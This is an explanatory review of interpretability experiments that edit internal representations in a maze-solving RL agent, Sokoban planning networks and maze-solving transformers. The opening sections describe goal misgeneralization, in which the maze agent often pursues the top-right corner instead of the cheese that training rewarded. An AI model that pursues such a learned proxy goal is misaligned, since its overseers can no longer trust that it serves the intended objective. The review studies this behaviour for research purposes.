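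During training, heading for the top-right corner and heading for the cheese required mostly the same moves, so the agent's success didn't show which goal it had learned. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent could still navigate the maze, but it sometimes ignored the cheese and went toward the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. An agent trained with the cheese always exactly in the corner ignored it anywhere else. Placing the cheese within a larger region during training made the agent more likely to seek it, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

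This makes the agent useful for testing goal inference. Researchers who think they have found its goal inside the network can check this in mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions.

The agent chooses between the cheese and the corner at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square, where the paths to them separate. In 5,239 mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the decision square, in steps or in a straight line, and when the cheese was close to the corner. These three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. The agent therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the maze affects which one it pursues.

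An edit that changes the represented location of the cheese to a distant square may fail because real cheese on that square would not attract the agent either. In mazes without inner walls, *Exploring shard-like behavior* found that adding cheese changed the agent's moves only near the cheese, although probes could detect cheese from the activations of every layer tested.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

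The agent's network is a convolutional network, not a transformer. It turns an image of the maze into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to certain patterns and roughly preserves where in the image they occur. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, high values in 11 of these channels moved with it.

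The later layers receive only these 32,768 activations. In Othello-GPT, attention could bring back the true board from the streams of earlier moves, but this network has no attention and no memory. If information about the true location survives an edit at this layer, it must be in activations that the researchers did not change. Those activations may contain another clear record of the location, or only traces of the cheese's image from which later layers can recompute it.

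Such traces probably exist. *High-level interpretability* trained probes on several networks of this design. The cheese's location was easier to read from the middle and later layers of a cheese-seeking network than from those of a corner-seeking or untrained one. But even the untrained network preserved some information about the cheese's location, partly because connections that skip layers carry the image forward.

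### Copying the channels from another maze

To test whether the 11 channels affect behavior, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze and copied the channels' activations into its run on the first. If the channels only record where the cheese is, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the agent should behave as if the cheese had moved to its location in the second maze.

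Across 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from another maze changed the most likely move at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the cheese's location. The 11 percent shows that they also carry other information that affects the move, such as information about nearby walls.

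The team also averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. The difference was small, and the researchers said they would expect a larger one if those channels depended only on the cheese. Averaging over the whole maze probably hides much of the effect, because on many squares the agent would make the same move wherever the cheese was.

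The other channels may also hold copies of the location, despite the result in the second row. When the researchers changed those channels, all 11 cheese-tracking channels still held the true location and could have kept the agent on course. A fairer test would change the 11 first, then the others.

### Redirecting the agent with one activation

A much smaller edit can also redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues chose a part of the maze and set the single activation at the corresponding point in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. They repeated the edit at every step because the network receives a new image before each move. The agent often walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner.

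Removing the information from channel 55 had a much smaller effect. In their original 2023 post, Mini and colleagues report that setting the whole channel to zero reliably but only subtly reduced the agent's cheese-seeking. This asymmetry is what we would expect if the copies work by an "or" rule.

However, the channels differ in how they affect the agent's behavior. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had a very different effect and seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers pointed to these differences when a commenter suggested that channel 55 encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is, not a motivation to seek it. They think each channel starts a slightly different computation that encourages cheese-seeking under its own conditions. The edits show that the agent uses the recorded location as a destination,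 but they don't identify where the network determines how strongly cheese attracts the agent.

### Comparing the edit with real cheese

To compare different edits, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and tried to send the agent to every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

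Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move $a_i$ on square $s_i$. Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable.

In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 after edits to channel 55 alone and 0.695 after edits to all 11 channels, which set one activation in each to +1.0. Editing more channels worked better than even a stronger edit to channel 55 alone, but placing real cheese on the target square worked better still.

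The average scores of 0.647 and 0.695 are not success rates, because a path can score high even if the agent rarely completes it. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the agent makes the right move with probability 0.99 on 19 of them but only 0.01 at one fork. It would follow the whole path less than 1 percent of the time, yet the path would score 0.79.

Moving the cheese changes the image and every record that the network derives from it, whereas editing the 11 channels changes only those channels. The edited mazes contained no cheese, so any other channel that tracks it would still have indicated that there was none. If only the 11 channels mattered, an accurate edit to them should have worked as well as moving the cheese. Because the edits worked less well, Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they didn't find.

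Some of the gap may also come from how crudely the edit wrote the location into the 11 channels. Real cheese may affect several neighboring activations in a channel, and affect each channel by a different amount, while the edit changed one activation per channel and set them all to the same value. The 16-by-16 grid also doesn't line up exactly with the squares of the maze.

A cleaner test would run the same maze with real cheese on the target square and the mouse in the same position, then copy the resulting values of the 11 channels into the run without cheese. Copying all 128 channels would reproduce the agent's response to real cheese exactly, because the later layers would receive identical activations. If copying only the 11 did not fully reproduce it, the missing information would have to be in the other 117. Without this test, the gap is good but not conclusive evidence of undiscovered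 copies.

### Subtracting the cheese from every channel

Mini and colleagues also found a way to remove the cheese from the network's activations without knowing which channels record it. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start each time. They subtracted the second set of 32,768 activations from the first to get the "cheese vector", and subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the agent moved through the maze.

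At the starting square, the result is exact:

$$A_{\text{cheese}} - (A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{none}}) = A_{\text{none}}$$

where $A$ stands for all the activations at this layer. The subtraction removes every trace of the cheese there, including any copies that nobody has identified. Once the mouse moves, the activations change and the subtraction is only approximate.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square. The agent often, but not always, moved as it did when the maze had no cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made its behavior somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the vector wasn't just damaging the network. A vector from one maze also worked in others if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems mainly to remove the agent's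 ability to detect cheese at a particular place.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal makes no difference. They found the reverse pattern for the top-right corner. To make a "top-right vector", they altered a maze so that its open path reached farther into the corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to, possibly because the original maze had no such path and there was little to remove.

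Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector both produced null results. A researcher who tried only these two edits could have missed that the agent's moves depend on both the cheese and the corner, as the opposite edits show.

### Why most moves did not change

When Mini and colleagues copied the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most likely move stayed the same in about 120 of the 200 mazes (60 percent), though the edit didn't necessarily fail in all 120.

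In some cases, the same move probably led toward both cheese locations. A maze may have hundreds of open squares, but the decision square has only a few exits, so each exit can lead to many different locations. The copied location may even be a wall, since the two mazes have different layouts.

In other mazes, the top-right corner may have attracted the agent more than the new cheese location did. When the researchers copied channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went toward the top right anyway. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, the unedited agent reached real cheese in the bottom-right corner in only 40 percent of 1,000 mazes, each 15 by 15 squares, so even a perfect edit would often have no effect there.

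Undiscovered copies of the goal's true location could also have outweighed the edit. Or the edit may have changed the moves' probabilities without changing which move was most likely.

Dividing the unchanged cases by the agent's original move would help to separate these explanations:

| Original move | Direction of the copied location | Likely reason the move did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the cheese | Same as the original move | Both locations call for the same move |
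| Toward the cheese | Different | Other copies still hold the true location |
| Toward the corner | Same as the original move | Both locations call for the same move |
| Toward the corner | Different | The corner goal prevails, or other copies weaken the edit |

The second row would be the most informative about hidden copies. At the decision square, the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. If the edited channels also place the cheese in the wrong direction, and the agent still moves toward the real cheese, neither those channels nor the corner goal explains the move. The most likely explanation is that the network still has information about the cheese's true location, although an unrelated habit could produce the same move.

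Moving the real cheese to the new location would help separate the two explanations in the last row. If the agent still goes to the corner, the corner goal is enough to explain why the edit had no effect. If the agent goes to the cheese, the edit failed to reproduce the effect of real cheese.

The published total doesn't divide the 120 mazes in this way, so we can't tell from it how many belong in each row. It also lacks a ceiling, which would be the share of the same mazes in which moving the real cheese changes the most likely move. If that share were 45 percent, the edit's 40 percent would be close to the most it could achieve. If it were 80 percent, the edit would have produced only half as many changes as moving the cheese. The comparison of 40 with 11 percent establishes that the recorded location matters, but we can infer little about how many other copies exist from the 60 percent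 of mazes where the most likely move didn't change.

### Later layers and a related agent

Close to the output, signals about which way to move replace the network's record of the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* found channels in the last convolutional layer that push the agent in particular directions. High activity in channel 73, for instance, pushes it right. When this channel was highly active at decision squares in mazes like those used in training, the cheese was to the right and the agent went right in 98 percent of cases. With the cheese outside its usual region, the agent still went right in 98 percent of cases, but the cheese was to the right in only 33 percent. In the other 65 percent, going right led to the corner.

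A successful edit to such a channel reveals little about the agent's goal, because the channel can point toward either the cheese or the corner. In the 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right, zeroing channel 121, which means "go up", raised the agent's success from 40 to 52 percent. The edit suppressed a move that is usually wrong when the cheese is at the bottom of the maze, so it could have raised success without making the agent pursue cheese more strongly.

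These signals are also spread over many channels. In one maze, zeroing 16 channels that seemed important changed the agent's move probabilities considerably, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. This is only weak evidence of redundancy, because some of the channels are never close to zero in normal operation.

Other agents may not have dedicated channels for their targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied a smaller convolutional network that collects colored keys and a gem. The same channels responded to every object, but their activity levels differed between objects. In a maze where the agent could reach any object directly, it normally took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 percent of the time.

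That study also edited single locations within channels, much as Mini and colleagues did with channel 55. Most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activity. Such an edit may redirect an agent through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The same may be true of the +5.5 in channel 55, since Mini and colleagues chose that value for its effect on the agent.

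## A Sokoban agent that rebuilds its plan after an edit

The maze agent has no memory, so an edit to its record of the cheese lasts for only one move. An edit could last much longer in an agent that carries information from one move to the next, such as one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and stores a plan in its memory. When researchers overwrote parts of this plan to make it worse, the agent often followed the worse plan while they kept repeating the edit, but usually switched to a better one when they stopped.

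### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a small grid of walls and floor with four boxes and four targets. The player has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In training, the agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earned slightly more.

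Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan from reward alone, without a built-in search procedure. Their best version, DRC(3,3), solved 99 percent of test levels from the easiest of three sets.

DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs all of them three times before every move. Each layer has a memory made up of channels, which are grids that line up with the board, much like those of the maze agent. Let $s_t$ be the whole memory after the computation for move $t$, $i_t$ the encoded image of the board, and $f$ one run through the three layers. Then

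$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

An edit made between two moves has to persist through nine layer updates before the next move, and every update takes the image of the true board as input. Othello-GPT could recover the true board only from the streams of earlier moves, whereas this agent gets it again from the game.

The repeated runs also improve the plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and showed it the starting board several times before letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and the plan that probes read from its memory became longer and more accurate. The computation that improves an unfinished plan could also replace a bad plan that a researcher has written into the network's memory.

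### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained and studied another DRC(3,3) agent. One of their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The probes used only the 32 activations that one layer stored for the square, yet they did far better than probes that used the board directly. The agent's memory therefore contained information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

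The researchers edited the plan by taking the probe's direction for the answer they wanted and adding it to the memory at that square. Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT's board in much the same way.

The experiment used levels built with a short route and a long one, and the unedited agent took the short route. In one set, the agent had to walk to an area that contained all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes were already next to targets, and the agent had to push the fourth along one of the two routes. The edit wrote "never" on the squares of the short route. It also wrote a direction on one square to send the agent or the box the long way. This was the first square of the long path when redirecting the agent, and the box's starting square when redirecting the box.

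Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers edited one layer at a time and compared the probes' directions with random ones of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
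| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the plan in its memory to choose its moves. However, the random controls did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, five random directions succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Apparently, disturbing the squares of the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way, whatever the disturbance represents.

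The success rates also don't show that a single edit would last, because Bush and colleagues wrote "never" on the short route again at every step. They also repeated the direction edit until the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. When they left out the "never" part, edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. Much of the success with the agent's routes therefore depended on an edit that was repeated at every step.

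The researchers wrote only one direction on the long route, but after four steps with the edit, a probe decoded a plan that followed that route. The network had extended the edited plan through recomputation, much as Othello-GPT rebuilt its board after Baldwin changed whose turn it was.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent starts near a box that it can push straight onto a target at the entrance of a corridor, but doing so blocks the way to another box. The unedited agent failed every level. Editing its plan to enter the corridor, or to push the first box elsewhere, let it solve levels it had failed.

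The right layer to edit depended on whether the target was the agent's path or the box's path. At layer 2, edits to the agent's path were highly successful, but edits to the box's path worked no better than random ones. At layer 3, edits to the box's path were much more successful than edits to the agent's. As in Othello-GPT, editing only the wrong layer would have given a misleading null result.

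### Readable plans that edits barely changed

Bush and colleagues built their levels so that a second workable route always existed. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on the hardest standard levels, where many alternative moves make the puzzle unsolvable. Their probes predicted the directions of the boxes and the agent, the next box the agent would move, and the next target it would fill. Each edit changed the plan only at the square where the box, agent or target currently was.

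For a probe with direction $p$, they made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raised the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

When editing a direction, they also set the scores of the other directions to zero. They then checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. The table compares the effect of these edits with each probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false predictions and missed cases and is 100 for a perfect probe:

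| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edit works, average | Edit works, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Probes could read all four kinds of information, but only edits to box directions often changed what the agent did. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for agent directions, yet editing the next box had even less effect than editing agent directions.

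Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits tended to fail when they would have pushed a box somewhere it could not easily leave, such as against a wall. For the best-case scores in the last column, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box. If the three attempts were independent, an edit that works 49.3 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 87 percent of cases, and one that works 7.1 percent of the time would do so in 20 percent. These figures are close to the best-case scores of 82.5 and 20.7 percent, so most of the apparent improvement could come from the extra attempts.

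Edits to the agent's direction worked 7.1 percent of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, but over 90 percent of the time for Bush and colleagues. The two groups trained their networks separately, and their experiments also differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. Bush and colleagues offered the agent a good alternative route, blocked the original one and kept repeating the edit. In their levels, the agent also chose its route before it reached any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues included steps where the agent was about to push a box, and its planned walking direction may not determine its move at those steps.

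### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reexamined the same network and found that the agent-direction result was almost null partly because of faults in the edits. The result therefore did not show that the agent's planned path had little influence on its moves. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 "path channels" that store the plan. Of these, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. If a channel for pushing right is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

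The researchers then edited these channels directly, without using a probe. They ran 10,000 tests and counted a success if the edit produced any alternative action, so the fair comparison is with the best-case scores of the probes:

| What they edited | Probe direction | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Agent movement | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Box movement | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Both | not tested | 88.1% |

The higher score for agent movement shows that the earlier result greatly understated how much the planned path matters. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the probe scores come from hard levels and the channel scores apparently come from medium ones. The 53.2 percent score also counts a success if any of several attempts worked. If there were three independent attempts, each would need a success rate of only about 22 percent to produce that score.

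The probes had worked less well because they gave weight both to the path channels and to other channels that merely correlated with them. Suppose one path channel controls a move and three other channels usually rise and fall with it. A probe might give all four a weight of 1. If all four start at zero and a researcher raises the probe's score to 10, the formula above adds 2.5 to each, so the path channel receives only a quarter of the change. A stronger edit would raise the path channel further but would also disturb the other three more. Taufeeque and colleagues found that very strong edits made the agent behave randomly.

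An accurate probe can therefore give a poor direction for editing, even when the network uses the information the probe decodes. A failed edit along that direction is only weak evidence that the information is unimportant.

The 53.2 percent is still well below the score for box movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that their score also included moves in which it was pushing one. If the edit always worked when the agent was walking and never worked when it was pushing, the score would equal the share of moves in which it was walking. Scoring the two kinds of move separately would test this explanation.

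The explanation is plausible because the network works out where the boxes should go and copies that plan into the agent-movement channels. For example, one channel for walking down copies a channel for pushing a box down, shifted one square up to where the agent has to stand. If a researcher edits only the agent's path, the network can recompute the original path from the intact box plan, without needing the image.

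Two other groups of channels represent only the agent's next action, and editing them worked 98.9 and 99.7 percent of the time. Like the maze agent's late channels, they are close to the output, so editing them reveals little about the plan.

### How the network restores a plan

The image writes parts of the plan into the path channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the network's weights and found that it builds a route in several steps:

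1. The encoded image activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

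These processes continue during an edit. Writing "push left" on a box's square can make that move prevail there for a while, but the network keeps restarting routes from the boxes and targets in response to the image. When the edit stops, one of these routes can become stronger and suppress what remains of the edited one.

The network also has several channels for each direction, with short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the direction of the second push until the agent has made the first. That direction then moves into a short-term channel. An edit that clears only the short-term channel could therefore fail because a long-term channel refills it, though the researchers did not test this.

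To find out how much the agent depends on stored plans, Taufeeque and colleagues ablated a channel by clearing its stored value and refilling it with what the network could compute from the previous image and the channels they had left intact. The channel still worked, but it could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Setting it to zero would also have removed what the network had just computed from the image.

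Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the number of medium levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to only 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 percent. The agent therefore depends on the plans it stores in the path channels.

But the agent still solved more than 40 percent as many levels as before, so it could often rebuild enough of a plan from little more than the current board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with no memory, which computes its plan from scratch at every step, and it solved 59 percent of medium levels, compared with 77 percent for DRC(3,3). A probe could read the future directions of boxes from its activations about as accurately as from those of DRC(3,3).

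### What happens when an edit stops

Most of these experiments measured the agent's moves while an edit was in place. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that once they stopped writing a worse plan into the network, the agent in most cases formed a better one and followed it, though they don't say how many cases they examined.

In one nearly empty level, the researchers edited the box's planned direction during the first four steps, and the agent followed the edited plan. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent switched to a simpler route. In another level with two equally good paths, they wrote one whole path into the agent's plan at the first step only, and the agent followed it to the end.

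This contrast suggests that the network does not undo every edit, and that a plan is more likely to last if no better one is available. Two levels are too few to establish this, especially since the edit that lasted covered a whole path, while Taufeeque and colleagues usually edited only one square. They suggest that the agent may have abandoned edited plans partly because the other squares still held contradictory information. In that case, the agent would be following what remained of its old plan and would not need to find a better one.

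### Undoing a plan and undoing a change to the world

Editing an agent's plan changes what it is about to do without changing its world model, which is what it represents as true. Suppose a researcher writes a nine-push route into the plan when the agent could get the box to the target in five. The agent still represents the same board, where five pushes are enough. If it aims to put boxes on targets efficiently, it should drop the longer route, so its return to the shorter one is some evidence of that aim.

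Editing the agent's representation of a target's position raises the same problem as the cheese edits. If the agent keeps pushing the box toward the old position, it may have reread the true position from the image, so its persistence is much weaker evidence about its aim.

The agent's return to a better route after a plan edit doesn't show exactly what it optimizes for. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the agent with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. So the network favored routes closer to completion and did not compare their total lengths. It normally finds short routes because it extends plans one square at a time, and short ones usually connect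 first.

The agent's return to a shorter route is thus better evidence that it keeps connecting boxes to targets than that it represents the penalty for each step. Researchers also disagree about how much the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues describe its planning as a search that evaluates routes. Taufeeque and colleagues initially found no sign that it generated several complete plans and picked the highest-valued one, though they had low confidence in this. Their later work found the competition between directions, which does choose between routes, but by how strongly each is activated.

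When Bush and colleagues added a wall to the real board across a planned route, the agent formed a new plan in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a better route, it changed its plan in only three of five. The agent therefore does not always look for improvements once it has a workable plan. If an edit to the agent's internal plan inserted a complete, workable route, the agent might keep it even though a better one existed, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had no preference for efficient routes.

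In an experiment on DRC(3,3) that comes closer to editing the represented world, Taufeeque and colleagues reversed the negative activations that mark a route as blocked by a wall. In their main example, the network then planned a route straight through the wall, although the image still showed it. Across 512 levels, this kind of edit stopped the network from erasing the neighboring part of the route in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The edit changed the wall's effect on the plan, not a general record of where walls are. It worked despite the unchanged image because the researchers intervened where information from the image would have corrected the route.

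Directly editing the represented world has been harder in a language model that moves through a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in which researchers copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. They used only pairs of grids that shared no best move, and only if the model already chose a best move in both. This avoids a problem with the maze experiments, where the same move could be right for both locations of the cheese.

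The researchers tried the edit on the tokens for the whole grid, on the tokens for only the changed cells, and at the points just before and just after the model's written reasoning. Probes could read the positions, but edits to a single layer did not easily change the model's move. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers. The edits just before and just after the reasoning also left the description of the original grid intact, so the model could have read the true positions again. Its failure to follow an edited goal position is therefore not evidence that it was pursuing some other goal.

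## Maze-solving transformers in which adding a passage works better than removing one

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited how two small transformers represented mazes and found that adding a passage worked better than removing one. The transformers received each maze as text, which stayed in the input during the edit, so adding a passage supplied information missing from the text, while removing one contradicted the text. Surviving copies of the passage could explain the difference, though some removals failed simply because one of the networks couldn't solve the mazes in the removal test even before the edit.

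### Mazes written as lists of connections

The mazes are grids of up to seven by seven squares. The input text lists every pair of neighboring squares joined by an open passage, in random order, followed by the start and the target. Each passage takes four tokens: a square, a linking symbol, the neighboring square and a semicolon. The network then has to write out the shortest path, one square at a time. The training mazes had no loops, so only one route led from start to target.

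The researchers nicknamed their two networks Stan and Terry. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6 percent of mazes and Terry solved 94.3 percent. They differ mainly in how they represent the order of tokens. Stan learned a list of numbers for each position in the text and adds it to the representation of the token there. Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens.

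In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's gather information about each connection at the semicolon that ends it. They attend from the semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which name the two connected squares. If the grid were colored like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads would attend mostly to the dark squares and another to the light ones. Neighboring squares always have opposite colors, so together the heads pick up both ends of the connection.

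### Finding the features for one connection

Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder approximates the stream at each token as a sum of features:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features. On average, about 21 features were active per token in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the stream with this approximation did not change the networks' behavior.

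To find the features for a connection, the researchers first compared mazes with and without it. This worked for only some connections, partly because adding a passage can change the maze's solution, which also changes the features related to the path. They then trained decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple tests, to predict from the features at a semicolon whether it followed a given connection. In Terry, one feature was enough for each connection, while Stan needed two, one shared by all connections and one specific to that connection.

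The features match the attention heads' behavior. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average over examples without that connection, the connection's features weakened. In Stan, each head mattered for the parts of the maze that its attention pattern had suggested.

### Switching a connection on and off

To add a passage, Spies and colleagues raised its feature to the highest value they had observed for it in a small sample of mazes. To remove a passage, they set the feature to zero. If the new value is $v$, the edit changes the stream by

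$$\Delta x = (v - f_k)\,d_k$$

where $k$ is the connection's feature. They ran 200 examples for each connection feature and counted an edit as successful if the network's path fitted the altered maze. The results cover only examples that the network had originally solved.

In the maze-solving transformer Terry, switching a feature on tended to work better than switching one off. For example, when the feature for a passage between squares (1,2) and (1,3) was switched on, Terry took a path that fit a maze with that passage, although the text did not list it. In Stan, another maze-solving transformer, adding a passage worked in 35 percent of cases, and removing one never worked.

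The successful additions are good evidence that both networks use these features to choose a path. The failed removals are harder to interpret, because the two tests differed in more than the direction of the edit:

| | Adding a passage | Removing a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Text | does not list the passage | lists the passage |
| New value of the feature | highest observed | zero |
| Semicolons affected | all of them | in effect, only the passage's own |
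| Correct response | use the new passage | find a route without it |

### Why every removal failed in Stan

Closing a passage on the only route through a maze leaves the target unreachable, so the removal tests used mazes with an extra passage, which the edit was meant to close. But listing the extra passage made the text four tokens longer, and Stan could not solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training. Spies and colleagues attribute this failure to Stan's learned position encodings.

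Stan's attention heads may help explain what goes wrong. Up to about the 100th token, they attend from each semicolon to the connection just before it. After that, they attend five and seven tokens back, to the squares of the connection before that one. If the heads copy what they attend to, they record one connection twice and never record the last one. A complete five-by-five maze has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens, so the change comes just after the end of such a list. Spies and colleagues do not link this pattern to Stan's failures, so this explanation is a guess.

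Stan's null results are not evidence of self-repair, because Stan already failed before the edit. They also don't show that its record of the maze has no effect on its output, since adding a passage sometimes worked. Adding a feature does not lengthen the text, and Stan could sometimes use the added feature even when it gave the maze more connections than any maze in training. Stan's later layers can therefore handle some mazes that it cannot solve from text.

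TaxiGPT, the city-navigation network described earlier, also shows that a network can fail while its internal map is accurate. *World Modeling in Transformers* tested it on trips with a median distance of 32 moves, although training trips started only 9 moves from their destination. TaxiGPT made an illegal turn on 8.5 percent of the rides, yet the researchers could decode the taxi's position with 99 percent accuracy. They traced most of the illegal turns to a weak position signal and interference from the features of other intersections. An edit tested on such long trips could fail because the network navigates them badly, even if nothing restored the original position.

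A simple check is to write the altered maze out as text and see whether the unedited network solves it. For removals, the network should also be able to solve the maze with the passage still open. Counting only solved examples may not have ensured this. Stan couldn't solve the mazes with the extra passage, so it would have had no removal results if the rule had applied to those mazes. The researchers may instead have checked the mazes without the extra passage. If so, some of Terry's failed removals could also come from mazes it couldn't solve. Only networks with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with longer lists, but they may not have solved them reliably.

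### Why a single direction was not enough

An edit can also fail because the researcher changes only part of a representation, or changes something else along with it. Spies and colleagues use Stan's two-feature code to explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed. A probe gives a single direction for each connection. In a network like Stan, that direction can mix the feature specific to that connection with the general feature that all connections share, so changing the residual stream along it also changes the shared feature.

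The direction that Stan's attention heads write for a connection best matched the specific feature minus 0.6 times the general one. Adding this direction at a semicolon would therefore strengthen the specific feature but weaken the general one. Switching on only the specific feature avoids this weakening, and it may work at an unrelated semicolon because the general feature is already active there.

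This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained linear probes on the token that marks the start of the path, not on the semicolons. By the second layer, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze from this token's activations. Editing a connection only there would leave its record at the semicolon intact, and later layers could read the true maze from that record. A failed edit at the path-start token could therefore result from recomputation, a poor edit direction or both.

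### What could explain the failed removals in Terry

Terry represents each connection with a single feature, so a two-feature code like Stan's can't explain Terry's failed removals. They might fail because information about the passage survives elsewhere in the network. The edit changes only the activations at the semicolons after the first layer, leaving those at the tokens for the two squares untouched. Attention heads in the five later layers could use those tokens to work out again that the squares are connected. If the network treats a passage as open whenever it has at least one record of it, adding one record opens the passage, but closing it requires removing them all. The reinforcement-learning maze agent showed a similar asymmetry when researchers edited one of its cheese channels.

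Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a record of the maze at the start-of-path token, so information about connections can exist outside the semicolons, at least in their networks. But this is weak evidence that a duplicate survives the edit. If later layers build that record from the semicolons, removing a passage there will remove it from the record too.

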